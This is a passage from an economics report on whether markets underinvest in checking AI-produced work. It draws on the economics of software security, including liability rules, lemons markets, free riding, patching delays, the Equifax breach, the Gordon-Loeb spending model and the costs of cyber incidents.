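# Why markets may underinvest in checking AI-produced work: lessons from the economics of software security

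## What does checking AI output involve, and who can do it?

AI systems now write software, legal filings, business reports and scientific analyses. Verification, or checking, means establishing whether such work is correct and fit for its use. The cost of checking has not fallen as fast as the cost of producing the work, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model of the economy on the gap between the two. Around 2001, economists studying software security began to ask why companies left known flaws in their products. Part of their answer was that the companies able to fix the flaws did not bear the losses. The same incentives may now leave AI-produced work unchecked.

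In a hypothetical case, a small software firm uses an AI coding system to write a billing program and sells it to an electricity supplier. The program works until a customer changes tariff mid-month. It then loses the record of the last payment and lists the account as overdue, and the supplier cuts off the power. Before anyone traces the fault, 2,000 households that had paid their bills lose power for a day or two. Spoiled food, missed work and hotel rooms cost them about $500 each, or $1 million in total.

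Three parties could have checked. The developer, the company that builds and provides the AI system, could have made the system generally more reliable, but it never saw this program or the electricity supplier's rules. The operator, the firm that used the AI system and passed the work on, had the code and could have read or tested it. The buyer, here the electricity supplier, knew the tariff rules best and could have run the old and new programs side by side for a month. The households are third parties who neither made nor bought the program, and they could check only their own bills. They also lose the most. The supplier pays for reconnections and complaints, the software firm may lose a customer, and the developer may never hear what happened.

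Checking the billing program differs from testing the safety of the AI model that wrote it. Safety tests examine how a model behaves across many situations, such as whether it deceives its users or helps with an attack. A model could pass every safety test and still mishandle a tariff change, or fail some and write a flawless billing program. This report is about whether markets do enough to check individual pieces of work.

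### Reading, testing, proof and a second AI

An engineer who reads the billing code can follow what it does with each payment and compare that with what the supplier asked for. Reading can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but its success depends on the reader's knowledge and patience. Omissions are especially hard to spot, and the billing fault is one, because the code that should carry a payment over to the new tariff is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and AI models checking chains of reasoning had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication.

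Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A passed test shows that the program was right on those inputs. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), how much more it shows depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected results are right, and the environment in which the program ran. Someone has to supply the expected results. If nobody at the software firm thinks of a mid-month tariff change, rerunning the same tests will not reveal whether the program handles one correctly.

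AI-written code can pass its tests and still be wrong often enough to matter. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repair real faults in open-source software. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test still failed on some input the tests didn't cover.

Formal proof can cover inputs that tests miss. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it on every input the specification covers. One fault in the SWE-Proof collection cut off part of a chart. The specification required the frame around the chart to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side, and the proof covered all charts, including those no test would draw. Such a proof still relies on assumptions about the existing functions that the new code calls, and it cannot show that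 the specification matches what people wanted.

That last limit is the most serious. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the share of faults that the model resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model wrote its own, it did no better than with no specification, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. For example, a specification for the billing program could require it to list every account with no recorded payment. The households would still lose their power even though the proof was valid.

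The cheapest way to check AI output is to have a second AI system review it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter criteria. The 810 reviews cost about $33 in model fees. The reviewers accepted the change in 290 of the 495 reviews of wrong changes (59%) and rejected it in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). Even at the strictest setting, they accepted 45% of the wrong changes. These rates are rough, because it is debatable whether the original request required what the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Two of the three authors also work for a company that makes an AI review tool. But Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found similar results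 with a different method. They tested how often AI reviewers found known defects in the past code changes that had introduced them. The best systems, which ran on the older GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects.

How reliably a check finds an error depends greatly on the kind of error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments, each with five functions and one planted bug per function. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as an off-by-one count, in every run. For bugs that only someone who knew the rules of the business would recognise, detection without a specification ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In all five reviews of one function that calculated rates, Claude complained about something else and declared the code correct. The billing fault is of this second kind, because nothing in the code looks wrong to a reader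 who does not know how the supplier treats a change of tariff.

A second AI may also make the same mistakes as the one that did the work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judging answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though the researchers hid where it came from. Using a different model helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026),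 which compared 15 models on the same factual claims, mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not eliminate shared errors.

AI checking is still useful, and it sometimes covers material that human reviewers skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were struck that the AI had examined the analysis code. One said that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find the problem the AI had raised.

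### How much checking is enough

Each of these methods costs something, and the strongest cost the most. Economists of accident law have a standard way of setting the cost of care against the harm it prevents, which Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. With invented figures for the billing program, where *h* is $1 million, the sum looks like this:

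| Checking before sale | Cost of checking | Chance of the fault | Expected harm | Total cost | Cost to the firm if it bears 20% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| An engineer reads the code | $10,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $50,000 | $18,000 |
| Reading, plus tests written with the supplier | $30,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Reading, tests and formal proof | $100,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $102,000 | $100,400 |

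The combined cost of errors and checking is lowest with reading and tests. Underinvestment means doing less checking than would minimise that total, so leaving some errors in is not necessarily underinvestment. Skipping the formal proof is the right decision here, although it leaves a 1% chance of cutting off 2,000 households. If the program only sorted the supplier's holiday photographs, and a fault could do at most $5,000 of harm, selling it unchecked would be best. So a finding that much AI-produced work goes out unchecked would not by itself show that anyone is checking too little.

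When the firm decides how much to check, it counts the whole cost of checking but only its internalised share of the harm, meaning the fraction it will have to pay. If that share is 20%, its cheapest choice is to have an engineer read the code without running the tests, which leaves the total cost of checking and harm $10,000 higher than necessary. On these figures, the firm pays for the tests only if it bears more than two-thirds of the harm, and it checks nothing if it bears less than one-sixth.

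The harm that the firm doesn't count is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. In *Economics and Internet Security*, for example, Moore and Anderson (2011) expect electric utilities to spend too little on protecting their control systems, because a long power cut costs society far more than the utility loses in revenue.

Insurance can further shrink the share of losses that a software firm bears itself. If the insurer pays all claims and cannot see how much checking the firm does, the firm has little reason to pay for tests. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Shavell notes that insurers know this and typically cover only part of the loss when they cannot see how much care the insured takes.

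### What the buyer can see

In principle, the market could solve the problem without help from the law, at least for harm to the buyer. Shavell points out that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller enough reason to take care. For example, an electricity supplier that could tell which billing programs had been properly tested would pay more for them.

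Buyers usually cannot see the quality of what they are buying, and this creates a market for lemons. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the idea, which comes from the economist George Akerlof, with used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the two equally likely will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, and the 100 good cars stay unsold, although buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good. Anderson used the model to explain why poor security products drove out better ones.

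The same can happen to the billing firm. If the supplier cannot tell a checked program from an unchecked one, it will not pay the extra $30,000, and a firm that spent that money on checking loses the sale to one that did not. Unlike a used-car seller, a firm that has not checked its AI-written program does not know whether it is selling a lemon, but it does know how much checking it did, and the buyer does not.

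A car buyer soon learns how good the car is, but the buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a driver whose car runs again after a repair but who cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck et al., explains that some economists use the term more broadly, for any good whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. The billing program fits that broader sense because a list of overdue accounts with some wrong names looks much like a correct one. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, make the same point about AI-written code that fails only in rare cases.

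The quality of checking is itself hard to judge. Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review product, and rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A firm that used it daily could easily believe it was well protected.

### What liability can change

The law can raise the internalised share by making the software firm pay for harm. Under strict liability, the firm must pay whether or not it was careless, so it faces the full total in the table and chooses reading and tests. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court sets that standard at reading and tests, the firm can spend $30,000 and owe nothing, or spend less and face an expected bill of at least $50,000, so it makes the same choice.

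Negligence is harder to apply well than strict liability, though, because a court has to work out how much checking was worth doing and find out how much the firm did. Under strict liability, it only has to observe the harm. Negligence also leaves the households to bear the remaining $10,000 of expected harm, so the firm doesn't bear the full cost of each new program and will sell too many. Shavell makes this argument about risky activities in general, and it probably matters more where AI has made an additional program very cheap to produce.

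Both rules depend on victims suing. A household that lost $500 will not start a case that costs more than $500, unless many households can sue together. Shavell shows that when a suit would cost more than the loss, victims may not sue, even where very little care would have prevented the harm.

They also depend on the firm being able to pay. A judgment-proof party cannot pay the damages it owes, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies this to firms as well as individuals. If the billing firm has assets of $200,000 and no insurance, it can pay at most 20% of the harm, which puts it in the last column of the table. It will then do no checking beyond reading the code, under either strict liability or negligence.

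Courts and legislators must also decide whom to hold liable. A long tradition going back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi places liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That is probably the software firm for a textbook coding error, but it may well be the supplier for the tariff fault, since the supplier knew the rule and had last month's accounts for comparison. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that this approach can fail when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows what care would cost the other. Care by one reduces the expected liability of both, so each has a reason to leave it to the other, and both take too little. Their model concerns parties who cannot bargain beforehand. The software firm and the supplier can specify in their contract who checks what, but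 the households have no part in that negotiation.

Do the parties able to check AI-produced work bear enough of the cost of its errors to do the checking worth doing? If they do not, what would make them?

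## Why did known software flaws go unfixed?

A known vulnerability is a reported software flaw that still exists in products or installed systems. The vendor's fix is called a patch, and users usually have to install it themselves. A flaw can therefore survive because the vendor does not write a patch or because users do not install it. Security economists explained both mainly by who pays for the damage. Figures from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a shortage of people to fix flaws also matters, and that AI has added to their workload.

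### Why vendors shipped insecure software

Anderson starts from three features of software markets. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, partly because other companies then write software that works with it. The first copy may cost millions to make, but further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have trained their staff on a program, or bought other software that depends on it, find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so vendors hurry to reach that position before their rivals.

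In theory, the present value of a vendor's customer base equals what it would cost all those customers to switch. If a million customers would each have to spend $200 to switch, the customer base is worth $200 million. A vendor that spends three months on security testing could lose most of that value if the delay lets a rival reach those customers first. Anderson describes the usual result as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in such markets.

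The maker of an operating system also needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict controls on what each program may do make more work for those companies. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with an administrator's full privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, add that vendors often strengthen security once they dominate the market, and then design it to make it harder for customers to leave.

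Customers might have paid for better security, but they couldn't recognise it, which made software a market for lemons. Anderson and Moore point out that sometimes the vendor didn't know how secure its product was either. According to Anderson, managers often bought products they knew to be second-rate from a big-name supplier, because that choice was unlikely to get them fired if something went wrong.

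Software licences removed much of the remaining pressure on vendors to fix flaws. A typical licence supplies the program "as is" and limits any damages to roughly the price paid. If a $100 program lets in an attacker who does $1 million of damage, the vendor owes the customer at most about $100, or 0.01% of the harm, though it may also lose future sales. People who never bought the program have no contract with the vendor.

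Anderson argued from economic theory and examples such as Windows, and did not measure how much each of these pressures mattered. A simpler explanation is that many buyers in the 1990s wanted new features more than security. If so, vendors were giving their customers what they asked for, and the losses vendors neglected fell mainly on people who were not their customers.

### Selling first and fixing later

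Being able to patch a program later makes releasing it early even more attractive to vendors. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether ten thousand or ten million customers will install it, so the cost per customer falls as the market grows.

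Suppose a vendor could delay a program three months to fix its flaws. Releasing it now would earn an extra $5 per copy but require $2 million of patches later. With 100,000 customers, the early release brings in an extra $500,000 and isn't worth it. With 10 million customers, it brings in an extra $50 million, so the vendor will release the program with its flaws.

If a carmaker earns an extra $50 per car by launching early but then faces a recall that costs $100 per car, it should wait, however many cars it expects to sell. The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* contrasts software with physical goods, for which market size does not affect the choice of quality. It also finds that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a maker of physical goods would, but spends more on repairs after the sale.

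In the model, however, a monopolist releases the program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that users gain from having the program sooner and the monopolist collects only part of that gain. When two firms compete, the one whose product offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and makes up for them with better patching. A flawed release is therefore not enough to show that the vendor underinvested in checking.

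This defence of early release depends on how well the software is patched afterwards. Patches are cheap for vendors partly because users install them. If each of the 10 million customers in the example spends $10 worth of time installing the patch, the total cost is $100 million, twice what the vendor gained by releasing early. Customers who decide the patch is not worth $10 of their time still have the flaw.

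### Why users leave patches uninstalled

A company that installs a patch may have to test it, shut a system down for a while and repair other software that the patch breaks. Factories and power stations may also have to stop their machinery. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, studied the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Most of the entries could affect industrial systems, but only 13% included a vendor's workaround or other protection for operators who could not install the patch.

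The cost of updating explains some of the delay in ordinary offices too. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, tracked the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% were using software with severe known vulnerabilities, even though secure versions existed. Whether an organisation updated depended partly on whether it used a cloud platform and whether the update was a small change or a major overhaul. But most of the variation had no obvious explanation, and not every organisation acted on news of a severe flaw. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues suspect that some organisations were not paying attention.

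Even an attentive user can fix a flaw in one program and miss the same flaw in another. *The Attack of the Clones*, an older study of 8.4 million Windows computers and 1,593 vulnerabilities, found that several programs on one machine often contained the same flawed code. Owners patched one program and believed they were safe. Some patched machines became vulnerable again when their owners installed another program that contained the old code.

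Users also have little reason to prevent harm to strangers. In 2000, attackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian observed at the time that people might happily spend $100 on protecting their own computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon or Microsoft.

### Free riding on other people's security

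Several parties often share responsibility for one system, and each may hope that the others will do the work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this with two parties. Party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. It tries to maximize *P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*, where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* describes how the two efforts combine.

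Varian considers three ways of combining the efforts and illustrates each with a city's defences. Under total effort, *F* is the sum of the efforts, as when a wall's strength depends on all the work put into it. Under weakest link, *F* is the smaller effort, as when attackers climb a wall at its lowest point. Under best shot, *F* is the larger effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

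Imagine two firms that depend on the same system. A failure would cost firm A $400,000 and firm B $200,000. A unit of effort costs either of them $100,000, and the chance of failure is *e*^(−*F*), so each further unit cuts it by about 63%. Varian's formulas then give these results:

| How the efforts combine | Chance of failure if each firm suits itself | Chance of failure that is best for both together |
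|---|---|---|
| Total effort, both decide at once | 25% (A does all the work) | 17% |
| Total effort, A decides first | 50% (B does all the work) | 17% |
| Weakest link | 50% (both do as much as B wants) | 33% |

Under total effort, A working alone would reduce the chance of failure to 25%, and B working alone would reduce it to 50%. Since A already does more than B would have done alone, B does nothing. A ignores B's losses, so it stops at 25%, although 17% would be best for the two firms together. Varian finds that under best shot, too, the party with the most to gain for each dollar of effort does all the work.

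The second row may be closest to the software market, because a vendor ships its product before customers decide how to protect themselves. If A can commit to doing nothing, B has to make the effort, but B cares less and stops at 50%. A's expected loss rises from $100,000 to $200,000, but it saves about $139,000 of effort, so it comes out ahead. Varian shows that under total effort, the system is never more reliable when the parties move in turn than when they move at the same time, and it may be less reliable.

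In the weakest-link case, any effort A makes beyond B's is wasted, so the firm that cares less sets the level for both. The 50% in the table is the best outcome the firms can reach on their own. They could also get stuck at a lower level, each waiting for the other to do more.

Anderson and Moore apply all three cases to software. The correctness of a program can depend on its weakest link, since one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities by testing depends more on total effort, and a system's overall design may depend on the best effort of a single security architect. When effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better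 programmers.

The best liability rule also depends on how the efforts combine. Under total effort, the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost should pay for everyone's losses. Under weakest link, Varian recommends a negligence rule, because both parties have to do their share and a party that will be fully compensated after a failure has no reason to do so.

### Equifax in 2017

Installing patches across a large company is largely a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one way in. Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, kept financial records on most American adults. In early March 2017, the volunteers behind Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, released a patch for a severe flaw. The US government's computer emergency team warned about the flaw the next day.

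The US Government Accountability Office described what happened next in a 2018 report on the breach. Equifax sent its system administrators a notice about the flaw, but the mailing list was out of date, so the notice did not reach the people who should have installed the patch. A week later the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed it on a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. On 13 May, more than two months after the patch came out, attackers began using that website to reach Equifax's databases. They went unnoticed for about 76 days, partly because an expired certificate had stopped a security device from inspecting encrypted traffic. They took personal data on at least 145.5 million people.

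Most of those people were not Equifax's customers. Lenders bought its credit reports, and the people described in them could not take their records elsewhere. Equifax's incentives were therefore weak in much the way Anderson describes. But it told its staff about the flaw and searched for it, so it had not decided that the patch was too much trouble. Weak incentives may explain its outdated mailing list and expired certificate, but ordinary disorganisation would explain them too.

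### How long known flaws last now

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the catalogue of exploited flaws that Huff and colleagues studied. By early December 2026, the catalogue had 1,814 entries with repair deadlines for federal agencies, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. These flaws should be among the first that anyone fixes, because attackers are already using them.

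Many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for weeks or months. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered about 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In the same period, exploiting software flaws became the most common way to break into a victim's systems and was the starting point for 31% of breaches.

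Qualys, the security company that supplied the patching data to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that, on that count, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, stayed open indefinitely. The median time from detection to repair was nine days, compared with Verizon's 43. The gap probably arises because a company has not fully fixed a flaw until it has repaired the last affected machine, and the last few take much longer than the rest.

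Some flaws last for many years. Four of the six flaws that CISA added to its catalogue on 26 August 2026 were years old (ComplianceHub, 2026), and two of those dated from 2015. The six also included a flaw in Citrix networking equipment that attackers were exploiting even though Citrix had released a patch on 30 June.

Repairs to companies' own applications are slower. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) uses data from Veracode, which sells code-checking tools and scanned 1.6 million applications. Half of the flaws were still there after 243 days. For flaws in outside code, such as open-source libraries, half were still there after 358 days.

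Some attacks began before a patch was available, so faster patching by users would not have stopped them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, compared the earliest evidence of exploitation with the earliest evidence of a patch. After discarding cases with unreliable dates, they found 59 flaws for which the evidence of exploitation came first, by a median of 7.6 days.

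### What happened to the flaws that AI found

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that by late May the company had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). A patch took two weeks on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it will rise as slower repairs are finished.

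The share of reported flaws that had been patched was no higher in the autumn. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects by 2 November. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, or 12% of the total. Many users may not have installed even those patches.

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally have before a flaw becomes public, some patches were missing from its count, and maintainers already had more work than they could handle. Several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The first reason explains less by November, although the total includes reports from the last days of October, which were still within the 90 days.

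False alarms probably explain only a small part of the gap. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. But when outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the AI's other findings, they judged 94% to be real flaws. That 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers were unlikely to think worth fixing.

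The security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), posted on Schneier on Security in June, he called it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. The dashboard now names many of the flaws whose disclosure period has ended and lists digital fingerprints for the others. Once Anthropic publishes the details of those other flaws, outsiders can use the fingerprints to check them against its earlier records. Neither the names nor the fingerprints explain why so many flaws remain unfixed.

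Companies repairing their own code seem to have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, businesses patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of another Claude model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that these businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. But the 2,100 cannot be compared directly with the 12%, because it comes without a count of the flaws found.

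Checking the findings has also become a bottleneck. By November Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report.

In 2001, Anderson imagined an army tester who finds 100,000 of the million bugs in Windows in a year, while a lone attacker finds one. The tester has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug, and by then he has sent Microsoft so many reports that it has stopped reading them. AI may let defenders find a much larger share of the bugs, but someone still has to read the reports and write the patches.

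### Weak incentives or too few people

A company with weak incentives leaves known flaws unfixed even when it has the staff to fix them, while a company short of staff fixes as many as it can and still falls behind. Higher penalties would reduce unfixed flaws more at the first company than at the second, at least until the second could hire more people.

The Qualys data look more like a shortage of repair capacity. In 2025 organisations closed more cases than in any earlier year, and the median repair time did not get longer. But the number of cases grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Verizon likewise found that the median organisation had about 50% more catalogued flaws to patch than the year before. Abbasi concludes that no increase in staff will close the gap and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells products that automate repair. Some of the growth in cases may also come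 from Qualys monitoring more machines.

Open-source projects face the same pressure with fewer resources. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs of flaw reports forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

Leaving a flaw open can also be the right decision. In June 2026, CISA (2026) told US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off less risky ones. Anderson and Moore recount an older debate about whether fixing individual flaws does much good. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that if a program has very many flaws, removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another, while the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Andy Ozment then found that different people were likely to rediscover the same flaws, which makes each repair more valuable. Ozment and Stuart Schechter also found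 that new reports of flaws in the unchanged core of the OpenBSD operating system became less frequent over several years.

Staff numbers depend on incentives too. A company that bears only a fifth of the losses from its flaws will hire fewer engineers than one that bears them all, and its security team will then truthfully report a staff shortage. The overwork of open-source maintainers may result from the free riding Varian described. Thousands of companies can depend on the same library, and each has a reason to leave the repairs to the others or to an unpaid volunteer.

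Incentives don't fully explain why flaws went unfixed, because even a company that paid for all the harm could not train enough engineers in a few months to handle a sudden rise in reports. Comparisons between industries are also weak evidence of how much incentives matter. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found faster repairs in regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications, and presumes that regulation is the reason. But those sectors may also have larger security teams, and the study's median repair time is 1,668 days while Verizon's is 43, so the two must be measuring different things. A better test would be a change in who pays for the losses while the workload and staff stay the same.

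## How much does a security failure cost the firms that could have prevented it?

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland built a simple model of how much a company should spend on security if it counts only its own losses. In the model's standard cases, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. A company that expects small losses will therefore spend little on security, even if a breach would cost other people a lot.

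Most security incidents cost the company that suffers them very little, but a few cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers disagree about how much investors care.

### The 37% limit

Suppose a company with no extra security has a probability *v* of a breach, and a breach would cost it *L*. Its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z* on security, the probability falls to *S(z)*, and the company picks the *z* that minimises *z* + *S(z)L*. Shavell's model of accidents has the same form, but with the harm to everyone in place of *L*.

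Gordon and Loeb assume that the company decides once, knows the probabilities and cares only about its average loss. They also assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it.

In one of the two standard cases, every extra dollar spent on security removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The risk left after spending *z* is then *S(z)* = *v*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the security works. The company's total cost is lowest when *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. This spending is a fraction ln(*x*)/*x* of the expected loss *vL*, where *x* = *kvL*. The fraction peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, when *x* equals e (about 2.72).

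When *x* is below 1, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the company should spend nothing. When *x* is very large, security works so well that spending a small part of the expected loss buys nearly all the protection worth having. The other standard case uses a different formula for how spending reduces risk, but the ceiling on spending is the same.

The ceiling depends on the model's assumptions. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed an example that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but where the best amount to spend reaches 50% of the expected loss. The billing firm described earlier also exceeds the 37% limit. If it bears 20% of the harm, its expected loss is $20,000, yet its cheapest choice is to spend $10,000 on having an engineer read the code. Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that a company can buy security in any amount, but the billing firm has to pay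 for a full reading or none.

The company's share of the harm usually matters more than the exact ceiling. Suppose that breaches at one company would cause $10 million of expected harm in total, and that each $250,000 of security removes 63% of the remaining risk. The formula above then gives these results:

| Share of the harm the company bears | Its own expected loss | What it spends | Expected harm that remains |
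|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $922,000 | $250,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $347,000 | $2.5 million |
| 5% | $500,000 | $173,000 | $5 million |
| 2.5% | $250,000 | $0 | $10 million |

A company that bears a tenth of the harm spends a little over a third of the amount that would be best for society, and leaves ten times as much harm as that amount would. It would spend the same $347,000 whether the harm to other people was $9 million or $90 million.

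### What incidents cost the companies that suffer them

Sasha Romanosky of RAND studied about 12,000 cyber incidents that the data company Advisen had collected for insurers. He counted what companies spent on investigating the breach, notifying and supporting customers, credit monitoring and legal action. According to *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (RAND, 2016), a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. For comparison, Romanosky cited an estimate that businesses lose 5% of their revenue to fraud.

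The cost figures come from 921 incidents, far fewer than 12,000, according to CISA's research review *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020). The median cost was $250,000, but a few very expensive incidents, the largest costing $750 million, raised the mean to $7.84 million. For data breaches alone, the median was $170,000 and the mean was $5.87 million.

CISA considers the mean a poor guide to cyber losses because extreme cases strongly affect it. In another dataset, covering 62 incidents at US public bodies, removing the largest incident cut the average from $2.6 million to $1.2 million. But in Gordon and Loeb's model, a company bases its security spending on its average loss, which includes the disasters. If a company has a 2% chance of an incident each year, its expected annual loss is $5,000 when an incident costs $250,000 and $156,800 when it costs $7.84 million. The model's ceiling on its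 security spending rises from about $1,800 to about $58,000.

A low typical cost of a failure is therefore weak evidence that companies have little reason to spend on security. Some companies may still act as if only the typical cost mattered, either because their managers have never seen a disaster or because the company couldn't pay all the damages it would owe after one.

Other sources that CISA reviewed give very different figures. NetDiligence collects insurance claims, and the Ponemon Institute interviews companies that have had a breach.

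| Source of the figures | Incidents | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky, Advisen data for 2005–2015 | 921 | $250,000 | $7.84 million |
| Cyentia, Advisen data for 2009–2019 | 1,900 | $196,000 | $19.1 million |
| NetDiligence, smaller companies | 2,003 | $48,000 | $178,000 |
| NetDiligence, large companies | 78 | $1 million | $5.55 million |
| Ponemon, US companies in 2019 | 64 | Not published | $8.19 million |

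The Advisen data come from published estimates, court records and freedom-of-information requests, so they probably over-represent incidents large enough to attract attention. Most insurance claims come from companies with less than $2 billion in annual revenue. Lost business makes up about half of Ponemon's US figure, and the other sources leave most of it out. Ponemon does not publish how it turns interviews into costs.

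Romanosky concluded that companies "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on protecting data. He also suggested that they might already be spending the right amount, which would make government action unnecessary. Schneier (2016) agreed in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. But Romanosky's figures leave out the time and money people lose when criminals use their data, so they cannot show that companies spend the right amount for society.

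### How investors react

Adding up a company's bills after a security failure can miss lost customers and future lawsuits. Its share price should reflect both, as far as investors can predict them. Researchers therefore use event studies, which estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market and compare that with how they moved when news of an incident came out.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies' shares lost 0.7% to 0.9% on average over the three days around the news, depending on the method. Earlier studies found losses of about the same size and usually judged them statistically significant.

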